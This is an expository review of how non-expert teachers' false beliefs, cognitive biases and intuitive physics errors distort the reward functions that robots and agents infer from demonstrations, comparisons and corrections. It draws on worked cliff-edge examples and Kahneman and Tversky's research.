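# Human cognitive biases and non-expert users as sources of systematic error in teaching robots and agents

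## How people teach robots and agents, and where a wrong belief enters

People can teach a robot or a software agent without programming it. They show it the task, correct it, rate its attempts or pick the better of two, and a learning algorithm turns those signals into behaviour. This approach is most useful when nobody can write the goal down. *Reward Learning*, lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), uses chess as the easy case, because a win scores 1, a loss scores -1, and everything else matters only as a means to that end. There is no such formula for a clean living room with nothing broken in it. Teaching by feedback also lets non-experts, people with no training in robotics or machine learning, act as teachers.

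A teacher's feedback depends on what the teacher wants and on what the teacher thinks will happen when the robot acts. These predictions are often wrong in consistent directions, but most learning methods attribute the feedback only to what the teacher wants.

### The terms, with one robot

A robot vacuum cleaner's *state* is everything that affects what happens next (its position, its battery charge, and which patches of floor are still dirty). An *action* is something it can do, such as driving forward or turning. The *dynamics* are the rules that determine which state follows. Researchers write them as T(s'|s,a), the probability of arriving in state s' after taking action a in state s. The action "forward" moves the robot forward nearly every time on carpet, but on polished hardwood the wheels may spin and leave it where it was.

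A *reward function* assigns numbers to outcomes, such as points gained for a cleaned patch and points lost for a broken vase. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. Given the dynamics and the reward function, a computer can work out a good policy. When the reward function is unknown, reward learning estimates it from human input.

The teacher also has an *internal dynamics model*, a set of beliefs, true or false, about what each action will do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives hitting a tennis ball into the net and skidding on an icy road as everyday examples of what can happen when this model is wrong. In both cases, the person may have chosen an action that would have been good if their beliefs had been correct.

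### What teachers do

In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 lay people videos of a simulated cleaning robot and a simulated robot arm, each learning a task, and asked after every clip how they would help. The 204 answers fell into five categories: praise or punishment, corrective advice, demonstration, information about the room or the goal, and deliberately holding back.

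Engineers have built learning methods around most of these. In a demonstration, the teacher does the task, often by steering the robot. *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a "robot puppeteer", Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. In a comparison, the teacher watches two recordings and picks one. In a correction, the teacher pushes the robot's arm or drags its planned path somewhere else. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) reviews a series of methods that treat such pushes as evidence of what the person wants, and adds a kind of correction in which the person moves something in the scene instead of the robot. People can also teach a robot by rating what it does or by switching it off.

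Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that nearly all of these kinds of data can be described as the teacher's choice from a set of options, each corresponding to some robot behaviour. In a comparison, the options are the two recordings, and in a demonstration they are all the paths the teacher could have shown. Pressing the off switch is a choice to have the robot stop rather than carry on. They interpret punishment as a preference for the behaviour the teacher expected over what the robot did. Punishment therefore depends on the teacher's belief about what the robot would do, which can be wrong.

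### From feedback back to a reward function

To learn from a choice, the algorithm needs a model of how people choose. The standard one is the *noisy-rational* model, also called Boltzmann-rational:

P(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, meaning the total reward expected from that action and everything after it. Under the formula, the teacher is more likely to choose better options but doesn't always choose them. If two options differ in value by 1, the teacher picks the better one about 2.7 times as often as the worse; if they differ by 4, about 55 times as often. Many versions multiply Q by a number that represents how reliable the teacher is. Psychologists and economists also use models of this form.

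The learner then uses the model to infer the reward function from the observed choice. It starts with a range of candidate reward functions and a prior probability for each, calculates how likely the choice would be if each candidate were the true one, and uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the candidates that make the choice likely. When the choices are demonstrations, this is called inverse reinforcement learning. When people judge an agent's behaviour and the agent then trains on the result, it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

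A wrong belief gets in through Q. Reddy and colleagues write the value out as

Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s') + γV(s')], with s' drawn from T(·|s,a)

R is the reward for the step, V(s') is the value of being in the next state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The average is over next states, and T gives their probabilities. Computing how attractive an action looked to a teacher therefore requires choosing which T to use. The teacher relied on his or her own beliefs about these probabilities, which the learner cannot see. In nearly all published methods, the programmer puts in the true dynamics instead.

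Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, call this the *matched-dynamics assumption* and say that people often make it without noticing. The assumption is still in use. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an extension for imperfect demonstrators, who may be slightly mistaken about the objective or more erratic than the learner's model assumes, but it has them plan with the actual dynamics of whatever environment they are in.

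Comparisons seem to have the same problem. A common formula assumes that the teacher adds up what happened in each of the two finished recordings, but people do not seem to judge this way. Van Roy recounts an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder to get to a key. An agent trained on people's comparisons climbed the ladder and stalled at the top, probably because people had favoured clips in which the player was heading for the key, and the agent learned to treat the ladder itself as the goal.

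When a teacher judges a clip by where the robot is heading, the teacher's beliefs about the surroundings matter again. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid with treasure to the right. A teacher who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer a clip of the robot moving left. If the grid does not wrap, and the learner knows this and scores each move by how good it really was, the learner will infer that the teacher sees something valuable on the left.

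### A worked example at a cliff edge

The rewards and slip chance here come from the game Shaheen and colleagues built for their experiment, but the two paths are simplified. The reward is −1 for each step, +10 for reaching the goal and −100 for a fall. One path takes 4 steps and passes a tile at the cliff edge, while the other takes 8 steps and stays clear of the edge.

Suppose the ground is firm and nobody can slip. The short path is worth 10 - 4 = 6 and the long one 10 - 8 = 2, so a teacher who knows the ground is firm picks the short path.

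Now take a teacher who wants the same things but believes that the edge tile, reached after two steps, causes a fall one time in three. The first two steps give a reward of -2. After that, there is a one-third chance of losing 100 and a two-thirds chance of walking two more steps and collecting 10, a net gain of 8. To this teacher, the short path is therefore worth -2 - 33.3 + 5.3 = -30. The long path is still worth 2, so the teacher sensibly picks it.

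The learner's model correctly treats the ground as firm, so it calculates that the teacher has chosen an option worth 2 over one worth 6. If it holds the penalties for steps and falls and the value of the goal fixed, it must infer that the teacher dislikes the edge tile itself by more than 4, although the teacher has no such dislike.

The noisy-rational model lets the learner treat the choice as a slip, but that explanation soon becomes unlikely if the teacher repeats the choice. A teacher who knew the ground was firm would pick the long path about 1.8% of the time, compared with 99.8% for a teacher with a dislike of 10 for the edge tile. A learner that initially assigned the dislike a 1% probability would raise it to 36% after one such choice and 97% after two. An agent with that dislike in its reward function will then take up to nine extra steps, in any building, to avoid a harmless tile.

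The person also doesn't need to believe that a fall is likely. With these numbers, a believed chance of 1 in 27 makes the two paths equally good, and any higher chance changes the choice.

Where the error ends up depends on which quantities the learner can adjust. If the penalty for each step is also unknown, the learner can explain the same choice by inferring that the teacher prefers longer paths. This is close to the case Shaheen and colleagues describe, in which users avoid a safe shortcut because they wrongly fear it. The opposite error is more worrying. If the edge is slippery but the teacher thinks it is firm, the teacher picks the short path. A learner given the true risk, and unsure only how bad a fall is, must then infer that the penalty for a fall is less than 4, although the teacher would have put it at 100.

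### Four things to be wrong about

The cliff teacher was wrong about the surroundings, but a teacher can also be wrong about the robot's body. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) describes a robot vacuum whose wheels cannot grip hardwood, so it may get stuck in any room that has it. The robot cleans everywhere except the hardwood living room, and the owner, who does not know about the wheels, gives it a low rating for the right decision. Mathematically, both errors are a wrong T, but a person might come to hold them in different ways, since someone who has lived with the floor for years may know nothing about the wheels.

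A teacher can also be wrong about *the agent's future competence*. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a fast road along a cliff or a slow one well away from it. A teacher who understands roads and cars perfectly might prefer the recording of the fast road, assuming the trained car will drive as well as the recorded one. If the trained car drives a little less precisely, it goes off the cliff. The teacher's capability belief was false even though their internal dynamics model was true. In the equation for Q, this error is in V, because a state's value depends on who acts from then on.

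Finally, a teacher can be wrong about *how the agent learns*. Hilpert and colleagues invited people to suggest ways of teaching a cleaning robot, and one suggestion was to "provide a map with dirty area and furniture". The robot couldn't use a map, because it learned by keeping a table of values for its moves and updating it as rewards came in. Since the suggestions were open-ended, they don't measure how often people misunderstand, but they do show the kinds of help people think to offer. A teacher with this kind of wrong belief may be right about the floor, the wheels and the robot's prospects, and still send a signal that the algorithm uses differently from how the teacher intended.

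### False belief, biased choice and noise

A teacher can choose poorly without holding a false belief. Their finger may slip or their attention may lapse, or they may know all the facts and still choose in a systematically biased way. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. They model such choices with hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people give immediate rewards too much weight: a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

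Treating this kind of bias as noise gives wrong answers. In one of their simulations, a walker ends up at a doughnut shop on two of three trips and at a vegetarian café on the other. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. Their own model, which does, assigns a probability of 0.59 to the walker preferring the café.

False beliefs and biased choices have the same effect on a learner that accounts for neither. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulates one demonstrator who underestimates how often unintended movements occur and another who undervalues later rewards, and finds a similar pattern of errors in the inferred reward. The remedies differ. Telling the cliff teacher that the ground is firm should change the feedback, as a randomised experiment has since confirmed, but the smoker has no false belief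 to correct. The learner may not be able to tell from choices alone which kind of teacher it has, and in some cases no number of choices would be enough.

Random error is much less of a threat, as the cliff example shows. If a teacher with true beliefs chooses between the two paths a thousand times, about 18 choices will go to the long path. The learner's model allows for slips and predicts this rate when the short path is worth 4 more than the long one, so the learner infers no dislike of the edge. More choices bring the estimate closer to the truth. If the learner misjudges how erratic the teacher is, then in the standard model it scales the whole reward function up or down, but the ranking of the paths does not change.

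If the teacher instead has a mild false belief, that the chance of falling is 1 in 20, the short path seems to be worth 0.6, and the teacher picks the long one in about 800 of the thousand choices. The learner settles on a dislike of 5.4, which is the believed chance of a fall multiplied by the 108 points that separate falling from finishing. With ten thousand choices, the learner would reach the same estimate with more confidence.

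The data would not look suspicious either. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) tests its method on a simulated teacher whose answers flip at random 10% or 15% of the time, on easy comparisons as well as hard ones, and points out that no reward function can explain such answers. The cliff teacher's answers can be explained by a reward function, but not the one the teacher actually has. Adding more teachers would help only if they erred in different directions, which depends on how people form their beliefs about chance, cause and motion.

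## Experiments on judgement: Kahneman and Tversky on causes, chance and confidence

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied how people judge chances, causes and their own accuracy. They argued that people rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that often work but fail in predictable ways. Their subjects made judgements about students, lawyers and pilots, never about robots, so applying their work to people who teach robots is mostly inference. In one of their examples, however, experienced teachers form a false belief about how a learner responds to feedback.

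### The flight school

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, describe a flight school whose instructors had agreed, on psychologists' advice, to praise every well-flown manoeuvre. The instructors later reported that the advice was wrong, because trainees who were highly praised for a difficult manoeuvre usually did worse on the next attempt. Decision Science News reprints a later version of the story, in which the instructors also scolded trainees after bad landings, saw the next landing improve, and concluded that criticism works and praise does harm.

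The instructors described what happened correctly but misjudged its cause. A flight depends partly on skill and partly on luck, and an outstanding one has usually had some good luck that won't be there next time. The next flight will therefore tend to be worse whatever the instructor says. This tendency for a more ordinary result to follow an extreme one is called regression to the mean. Kahneman and Tversky explain that it is inevitable here because pilots perform unevenly and improve only slowly from one attempt to the next. According to OnlineStatBook's *Regression Toward the Mean*, the effect is stronger when chance plays a bigger part.

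The size of the illusion is easy to work out. Measure each flight by its distance from the average, in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance), and call the distance x. Let r be the correlation between one attempt and the next, and e the true effect of the instructor's comment. Then, on average,

change from this flight to the next = (r − 1)x + e

If the correlation between successive flights is 0.5, a trainee who flies 2 above average will, without any comment from the instructor, fly 1 above on average the next time. If praise adds 0.2, the next flight will average 1.2 above, so the instructor sees an average drop of 0.8 after using a method that works. If flights follow a bell curve, the instructor will see a worse flight after this praise about 82% of the time. If scolding lowers performance by 0.2, a trainee who flew 2 below average will next fly 1.2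 below on average, and the instructor sees an average gain of 0.8 after using a method that does harm.

More flights won't correct this, because the average drop after praise settles at 0.8 and the instructor only becomes surer of it. The instructor needs a comparison with good flights that nobody praised. The flights after those would be 1.0 above average, compared with 1.2 after praised ones. Individual flights vary so much that an 80% chance of detecting this difference would require roughly 300 praised and 300 unpraised flights.

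A simpler check is to look backwards in time, because regression occurs in that direction too. The flight *before* an outstanding one is also, on average, only 1 above average, and praise that came later can't have caused that. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* makes the same point about height. Tall adults tend to have parents shorter than themselves, and tall parents tend to have adult children shorter than themselves, so the first pattern isn't by itself evidence that diets have improved. Scientists still regularly offer causal explanations for patterns that regression produces.

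### Tests of the flight-school lesson

Kahneman and Tversky put the instructors' problem to psychology graduate students and asked how the psychologist should reply. The students had surely studied regression in their statistics courses, but none mentioned it. They suggested praise might not work on pilots or might make them overconfident, and some doubted that the instructors had seen what they reported.

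A second question gave the students a stronger hint. It described a person picked at random who scored 140 on an IQ test, stated that the score was the sum of a true score and a random error, and asked for 95% confidence limits on the true score. Since 140 is far above average, the error was probably positive. If the average is 100 and nine-tenths of the variation in scores reflects real differences, the best guess for the true score is 136. But 73 of the 108 students gave limits symmetric around 140. Another 24 correctly shifted their limits downwards, and 11 shifted them upwards.

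Kahneman and Tversky write that when people do notice regression, they "typically invent spurious dynamic explanations for it". "Dynamic" here refers to a story about what caused a change, not to the T of the learning equations. One of their examples is a claim that training in reading facial expressions helps people who did badly on a first test and harms those who did best, a result that regression alone would produce.

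The students' answers show that people don't think of regression, but not that they come to believe in punishment. Schaffner (1985) tested whether they do in *Specious Learning About Reward and Punishment*. Participants played a teacher trying to get a pupil to school by 8:30. Each day a computer showed an arrival time between 8:20 and 8:40, and the participant could praise, reprimand or say nothing. The arrival times did not depend on the participant's response, yet about 70% of participants concluded that reprimands worked better than praise.

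Notz, Boschman and Bruning (2001), in *Punishment Without Cause*, tested this in the field, again with subordinates whose performance was entirely random, and found only partial support. Leaders who thought their subordinates were able punished them increasingly over time but rewarded them about as much as before. Leaders who thought their subordinates were not able rewarded them less over time and punished them about as much as before, but this trend was not statistically significant. Both changes were in the direction that regression predicts, and leaders' beliefs about their subordinates' ability affected whether punishment or reward changed.

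People have some ability to judge the effects of their actions. In *When is a causal illusion an illusion*, participants clicked a mouse and said whether the click had caused a gain of points, a loss or no change. By the end of the sessions they were right nearly 80% of the time. They were too ready to see a connection after a gain, and this bias was stronger in people who had clicked a lot when clicking made no difference. This may be because frequent clicking leaves few chances to see what happens without a click. The flight instructors had no chance to see what followed a success without praise, because they praised every one.

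The review *Illusions of causality* distinguishes two kinds of superstition about unpleasant events, and the later version of the flight-school story contains both. In the first, an action such as touching wood seems to prevent or end something bad, as scolding seemed to end bad flying. In the second, an action such as sitting in row 13 seems to cause something bad, as praise seemed to cause worse flying.

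The same illusion could arise with robots, because many learning agents meet the conditions for it. A reinforcement learner tries random actions to find out whether they are any good, so its best runs are partly lucky, and one piece of praise usually changes its policy only a little. Early in training, its results may be nearly all chance. If the correlation between runs is zero, a run 2 above average is followed by an average drop of 2, so the illusion would be strongest when a beginner is forming first impressions of the robot. If the correlation is 0.9, the average drop is only 0.2, and praise that improved the next run by 0.2 would seem to have no effect.

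The experiments on pupils and subordinates don't settle whether teachers would draw the instructors' conclusion from such a robot, because people may have different theories about machines than about people. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* that how people reward and punish depends on what they expect of the learner. A teacher who did draw the instructors' conclusion would stop praising good runs, and an algorithm that learns from praise would lose the signal it needs.

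### Representativeness: judging by resemblance

Kahneman and Tversky argue that people fail to expect regression because they rely on a heuristic called representativeness. People judge how likely an outcome is by how well it matches the evidence. An excellent flight looks like the work of an excellent pilot, so people expect another. This leads to errors because resemblance does not depend on how reliable the evidence is or how common the outcome is.

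In their clearest experiment on this, Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. By Bayes' rule, the odds in the second group should be (70/30)/(30/70), or 5.44 times those in the first. If the first group gives 50%, the second should give about 84%. The average answers were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

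People knew how to use the proportions. Asked for the chance that a man they knew nothing about was an engineer, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. But one of the five descriptions was deliberately uninformative. It said that Dick was 30, married without children, able, motivated and popular with colleagues. Both groups put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%, so the useless description had made them ignore the proportions.

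Warning people that the evidence is poor may not help much either. In a related task, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to rank students' likely fields of study from brief sketches. They told one group that such predictions are right about 55% of the time, and told another group 27%. The second group was less confident, but its rankings were hardly any closer to how common the fields were.

Someone teaching a robot could make the same mistake. Suppose the manufacturer correctly says that an arm drops seven cups in ten, and the owner then watches it approach a cup slowly and smoothly, as a careful person would. The owner may ignore the manufacturer's figure and expect this cup to survive, which would be a false belief about the dynamics.

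Representativeness could also distort a teacher's capability belief. The nearest evidence is a master's thesis by Beyth, which Kahneman and Tversky report. Statistics students read seven accounts of a trainee schoolteacher giving a practice lesson. Some rated the lesson, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were as extreme as the ratings, even though much can happen in five years. People who compare recordings face a similar gap between the clip and the finished agent, as in the cliff-road example of Dandekar and colleagues.

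### Availability: judging by what comes to mind

People also judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a heuristic that Tversky and Kahneman named in a second 1973 paper, *Availability*. In one experiment they played people recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. Afterwards, 80 of 99 people wrongly thought that the sex with the famous names had more names on the list. Famous names were easier to recall, so there seemed to be more of them.

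A robot going over a cliff is easier to recall than a robot walking past one. A teacher who sees one fall in 50 crossings has seen a rate of 2%. In the worked example at the cliff edge, the choice flips at a believed risk of 1 in 27, or 3.7%, so the memory of that fall would only have to double the teacher's estimate for the teacher to start avoiding the edge. A teacher could also underestimate a risk, because they may not remember a wheel that slips slightly and recovers. The experiment with names doesn't show how strong either effect would be with a robot, but it suggests that the vividness of a failure could influence feedback separately from its frequency.

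### The illusion of validity

Kahneman and Tversky's work on confidence gives little reason to think that asking teachers how sure they are would screen out false beliefs. They asked people to predict students' grades from pairs of aptitude tests and told them that all the tests predicted grades equally well. The tests in one pair were highly correlated, and those in the other were uncorrelated. People were more confident when using the correlated pair, because its scores agreed, but the uncorrelated pair allows better predictions.

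When two tests are strongly correlated, the second adds little new information. If each test has a correlation of 0.4 with grades, the two together reach 0.57 when they are uncorrelated with each other, but only 0.42 when they correlate at 0.8. Kahneman and Tversky call unjustified confidence of this kind the *illusion of validity*. They add that people are especially confident when they predict outstanding success, although such extreme predictions tend to be the least accurate.

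Ten successful runs by a robot vacuum on the same carpet are like ten correlated tests. Their consistent results make the owner confident but barely help predict how the vacuum will perform on hardwood. Five runs on five different floors would probably give less consistent results but a better prediction.

Knowing about the illusion doesn't remove it. Kahneman came across it as a young man assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), recount that statistics from the training school showed the assessments were almost worthless, yet Kahneman was still just as convinced that he understood each candidate. If people who teach robots are like this, a learning method that gives more weight to confident answers could give more weight to false beliefs.

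### Gigerenzer's objection

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many of these errors come from how experimenters ask their questions. One of his objections in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) is that, on some respectable views of probability, a single case has no probability, so there is no correct answer when an experimenter asks how likely it is that Dick is an engineer.

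Gigerenzer also had experimental evidence. In a well-known problem, people read about Linda, a politically active graduate, and most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the psychologist Klaus Fiedler asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description, the share of people making the error fell from more than eight in ten to about two in ten. When Gigerenzer and colleagues reran the engineer and lawyer problem and let people draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, they took much more notice of the proportions of engineers and lawyers.

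Kahneman and Tversky answered in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996). They had reported in 1983 that counting helps with problems like Linda's, and they had always said that heuristics are usually useful. Counting also does not remove every error. People who listened to the lists of names were judging how many there were, and most got it wrong.

This objection does little to weaken the flight school example. The instructors already relied on counts, and their counts were right. Asking them "how many flights in 100?" instead of "how likely?" would not have helped, because they were wrong about the cause.

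Gigerenzer also complained that "representativeness" is too vague a label to explain much, and this objection is more serious here. A humanoid robot might strike one owner as careful because it resembles a careful person, and another as dangerous because it resembles a robot in a film. The heuristic fits both reactions, so we can't use it to predict how an owner will react. Regression arithmetic does predict a direction and a size, so the flight-school effect is a better candidate for a systematic error in robot teaching than anything based on resemblance alone. Researchers could also easily ask robot teachers for counts, such as how many of the next 100 crossings will end in a fall, and see whether their answers improve.

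### Distorted choices without a false belief

So far the trouble has been false beliefs. But a person can know a risk exactly and still choose as if it were larger. Kahneman and Tversky described this in prospect theory, their account of how people choose between gambles. In the theory, a person making a choice replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p). Tversky and Kahneman fitted this formula to people's choices in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992):

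w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

For gains, they estimated γ at 0.61, so a 1% chance counts as about 5.5% and a 99% chance as only about 91%. For losses, they estimated it at 0.69, so a 1% chance counts as about 4%.

In the cliff example, suppose the edge tile causes a fall 1% of the time, and the teacher and the learner both know this. The short path has an expected value of 4.9 and the long path 2. A teacher who gives the fall a weight of 4%, but otherwise averages the outcomes correctly, will value the short path at about 1.7 and take the long one. (This leaves out other parts of prospect theory, including an extra aversion to losses.) The learner will still infer that the teacher dislikes the tile, even though it has the right dynamics and is right about what the teacher believes.

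Like the smoker, this teacher has no false belief to correct, but makes exactly the same choices as someone who falsely believes the risk is 4%. Asking the teacher to state the risk might show whether the teacher holds that false belief.

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), Kwon and colleagues gave robots a model of people based on prospect theory, including probability weighting, and compared it with the noisy-rational model. One study involved driving decisions. In another, people stacked cups with a robot arm and could build either an efficient tower that might collapse or a stable one that took more work. The prospect-theory model predicted people's choices better when the outcome was uncertain, and robots that used it worked with people more safely and efficiently. This is direct evidence about how people behave with robots, although they were working alongside the robot rather than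 teaching it.

Hertwig and colleagues (2004) found that people who learn the odds by sampling outcomes tend to choose as if rare events were *less* likely than they are, partly because small samples often contain no rare events. A teacher who watches 20 crossings with a 1% risk of a fall has an 82% chance of seeing none. So teachers who have only watched the robot may not be cautious enough, while those who have read about the danger may be too cautious.

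### Would experience help?

Practice should correct at least some of these errors. Gary Klein had spent his career studying experts with good intuitions, such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had studied how intuition goes wrong. They set out to write about their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman and Klein conclude that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues, and enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, because the infections had recognisable signs and the nurses had seen many sick babies. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts have no reliable cues to learn.

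Some environments are worse than irregular because experience in them teaches the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein call these environments "wicked", a term they borrow from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands. The hunches came true because he was infecting the patients. The flight school was also wicked in this sense, because the instructors had plenty of practice and immediate feedback, yet grew surer of a false belief with each flight. In Kahneman and Tversky's words, people are "most often rewarded for punishing others, and punished for rewarding".

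A beginner with a robot almost by definition lacks the required practice, and often gets poor feedback too. Someone who compares recordings may never see the agent that trains on their answers. Someone who gives a demonstration may have to wait until training finishes to see a result, which also reflects many other demonstrations. The robot also changes as it learns, so what the teacher noticed about it may no longer hold a few days later.

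Even long practice might produce skill in only part of a job. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the norm among professionals. Auditors, for instance, can be expert on accounts receivable but much weaker on signs of fraud. A worker who steers a robot arm for eight hours a day gets instant feedback on where the arm goes and should become good at predicting it. The same worker may get no feedback on which demonstrations help the robot learn, and an unskilled guess about that would feel much like a skilled one.

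Beginners are most likely to meet both conditions in the physical world. Objects fall, roll and slide in regular ways, and everyone has watched them do it since infancy. If practice in a regular environment is enough, beliefs about motion should be among the most accurate that beginners bring to teaching a robot.

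## Experiments on physical intuition: how people think objects move

Despite this lifelong practice, many people draw the wrong path when asked where a moving ball will go next. These drawings are the most direct laboratory evidence that people hold false beliefs about dynamics. Psychologists still disagree about whether the same beliefs guide people when they catch, throw or steer something.

### Tubes, pendulums and dropped objects

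In 1980 Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green of Johns Hopkins University showed students drawings of curved tubes lying flat and asked them to draw the path a ball would take after shooting through each one. The correct path is a straight line in the direction the ball was moving as it left the tube, because the wall that bent its path no longer pushes it sideways. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, 33% of the 47 students drew a curved path for a C-shaped tube.

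Physics courses reduced the error but did not eliminate it. Across this study and several later ones, about 36% of answers from people who had taken physics courses were curved, compared with 49% from people who had never studied physics.

The same three psychologists used a pendulum in *Naive Beliefs in "Sophisticated" Subjects* (1981). Participants drew the path a ball swinging on a string would take if the string were cut. At the end of a swing the ball is briefly still, so it falls straight down, while at the lowest point it is moving horizontally, so it falls in a forward arc. About a third of the participants thought that a ball released at the end of its swing would fly off in an arc. In *Principles Underlying Human Physical Prediction*, Smith (2015) repeated the task with 32 students and four cutting points, and only 6% drew all four paths correctly.

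The third classic problem concerns an object dropped by someone walking. Many people say it falls straight down from the point of release, a mistake that McCloskey, Washburn and Felch named the straight-down belief in 1983. The object actually keeps the walker's forward speed as it falls. If someone walking at 1.4 metres per second drops a pen from one metre up, it lands about 60 centimetres ahead of the release point, level with the walker.

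The error is larger with a drone. If a drone flying at 5 metres per second releases a parcel from 10 metres up, the parcel travels about 7 metres forward before it lands, ignoring air resistance. An operator who believes the parcel will fall straight down would release it directly over the target. A learner that assumes matched dynamics would infer that the operator wanted the parcel to land about 7 metres beyond the target.

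These beliefs do not steadily become more accurate with age. Kaiser, Proffitt and McCloskey (1985), in *The development of beliefs about falling objects*, found that the youngest children generally expected a ball to fall straight down, both when it rolled off a table and when it dropped from a moving model train. Older children did better on the table problem. But Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, found that preschoolers did as well as college students on the curved-tube problem, and school-age children did worse than either.

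### One wrong theory, or many improvised answers?

McCloskey proposed that people hold a theory much like one from medieval Europe. In the definition diSessa (2004) quotes, setting an object in motion gives it an internal force, or "impetus", which keeps it moving and gradually runs out. Under this theory, a ball leaving a curved tube would carry some curved impetus with it and straighten out as the impetus faded. Students who explained their drawings did talk about a "momentum" that died away.

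diSessa describes a long dispute over whether untrained people have anything as orderly as a theory. Smith points out that the same person may draw a curved path for one tube and a straight path for another that only bends less. When Smith sorted the pendulum drawings by type, no single pattern fitted more than 22% of the students.

If everyone shared one wrong theory, the designer of a robot that learns from people could write it down as a single T and use it to interpret everyone's feedback. If people instead assemble an answer on the spot from whatever the scene brings to mind, their beliefs may shift with the camera angle or the wording of a question, and the designer would have to measure them again for each new interface. The variety of the drawings favours this second possibility.

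### Does it help to see the motion?

Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, showed people possible paths for the ball leaving the tube and asked which was correct. Adults chose better when they saw the ball moving along each path than when they saw still pictures. *Infants' Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion* notes a similar result for objects dropped from a moving carrier. The motion looks natural to adults only if the object follows the correct curve, although many of them get the path wrong when they have to work it out.

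Familiar settings help too. People who heard that the curved tube was a garden hose correctly predicted that the water would come out in a straight line. But solving the hose problem did not help people with the ball and tube.

Watching objects move does not always correct people's mistaken beliefs about motion. Up to half of the people in experiments by Hecht and Bertamini (2000) believed that a thrown ball keeps speeding up after it leaves the hand. In fact, nothing pushes the ball forward after release, and gravity slows it as it rises. Animated throws did not remove the error when the ball was thrown at a shallow angle. People also think a pendulum looks most natural when it swings more slowly than a real one would, and players steer a simulated lander as if the game ran more slowly than it does.

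People's accuracy also seems to depend on whether they see the outcome or only what leads up to it. In a second experiment, Smith let 33 students watch the pendulum swing before they drew the ball's path, while 34 others saw only a still picture. Watching did not make the drawings more accurate. For a string cut at the end of the swing, 6% of those who had watched drew the correct path, compared with 24% of those who had seen only the picture, apparently because the watchers thought the ball was still moving sideways.

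A teacher who compares two recordings sees the outcome, which should help them judge the motion in each clip. But they can't see what the robot would do after the clip ends, so they still have to predict it.

Proffitt and Gilden (1989) argued that some kinds of motion are harder to understand than others because people can attend to only one physical property at a time. For a falling ball, following the position of its centre is enough. For a spinning wheel, shape and rotation matter as well, and intuition fails. People also have trouble with collisions. When asked which of two colliding objects is heavier, they let the objects' bounciness influence their answer, although it is irrelevant.

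*Rolling Motion Along an Incline* concludes from later research that this difficulty is real but depends on context. People misjudge motion in sparse displays, but they accurately time their muscles to catch balls of different weights falling from different heights. The difficulty could affect people teaching robots, since even a simple arm has several joints whose motions affect one another.

### Correct physics with uncertain inputs

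A newer account starts from these successes. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposes that people predict motion much as a video game does, by moving objects forward in small steps under roughly correct rules. People can't see exactly where everything is, so they run the simulation a few times from slightly different starting points and combine the results. Psychologists call this the "noisy Newton" account.

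Battaglia and colleagues tested this by showing 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks and asking whether each would fall. People were right only 66% of the time. Their average answers correlated at 0.92 with the noisy simulation and at 0.64 with an exact one that used every block's true position. The best-fitting version assumed that people misjudge each block's position by about a fifth of the length of its shorter side and allow for something like a light tap.

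One delicately balanced tower stood, although it looked certain to fall. People rated it among the least stable, and the noisy simulation produced the same result, because almost any small shift in the blocks would bring it down. Random uncertainty about the blocks therefore produced an error in one direction, toward predicting a fall. People's answers did not improve over six rounds of practice, even though they were shown the true outcome each time.

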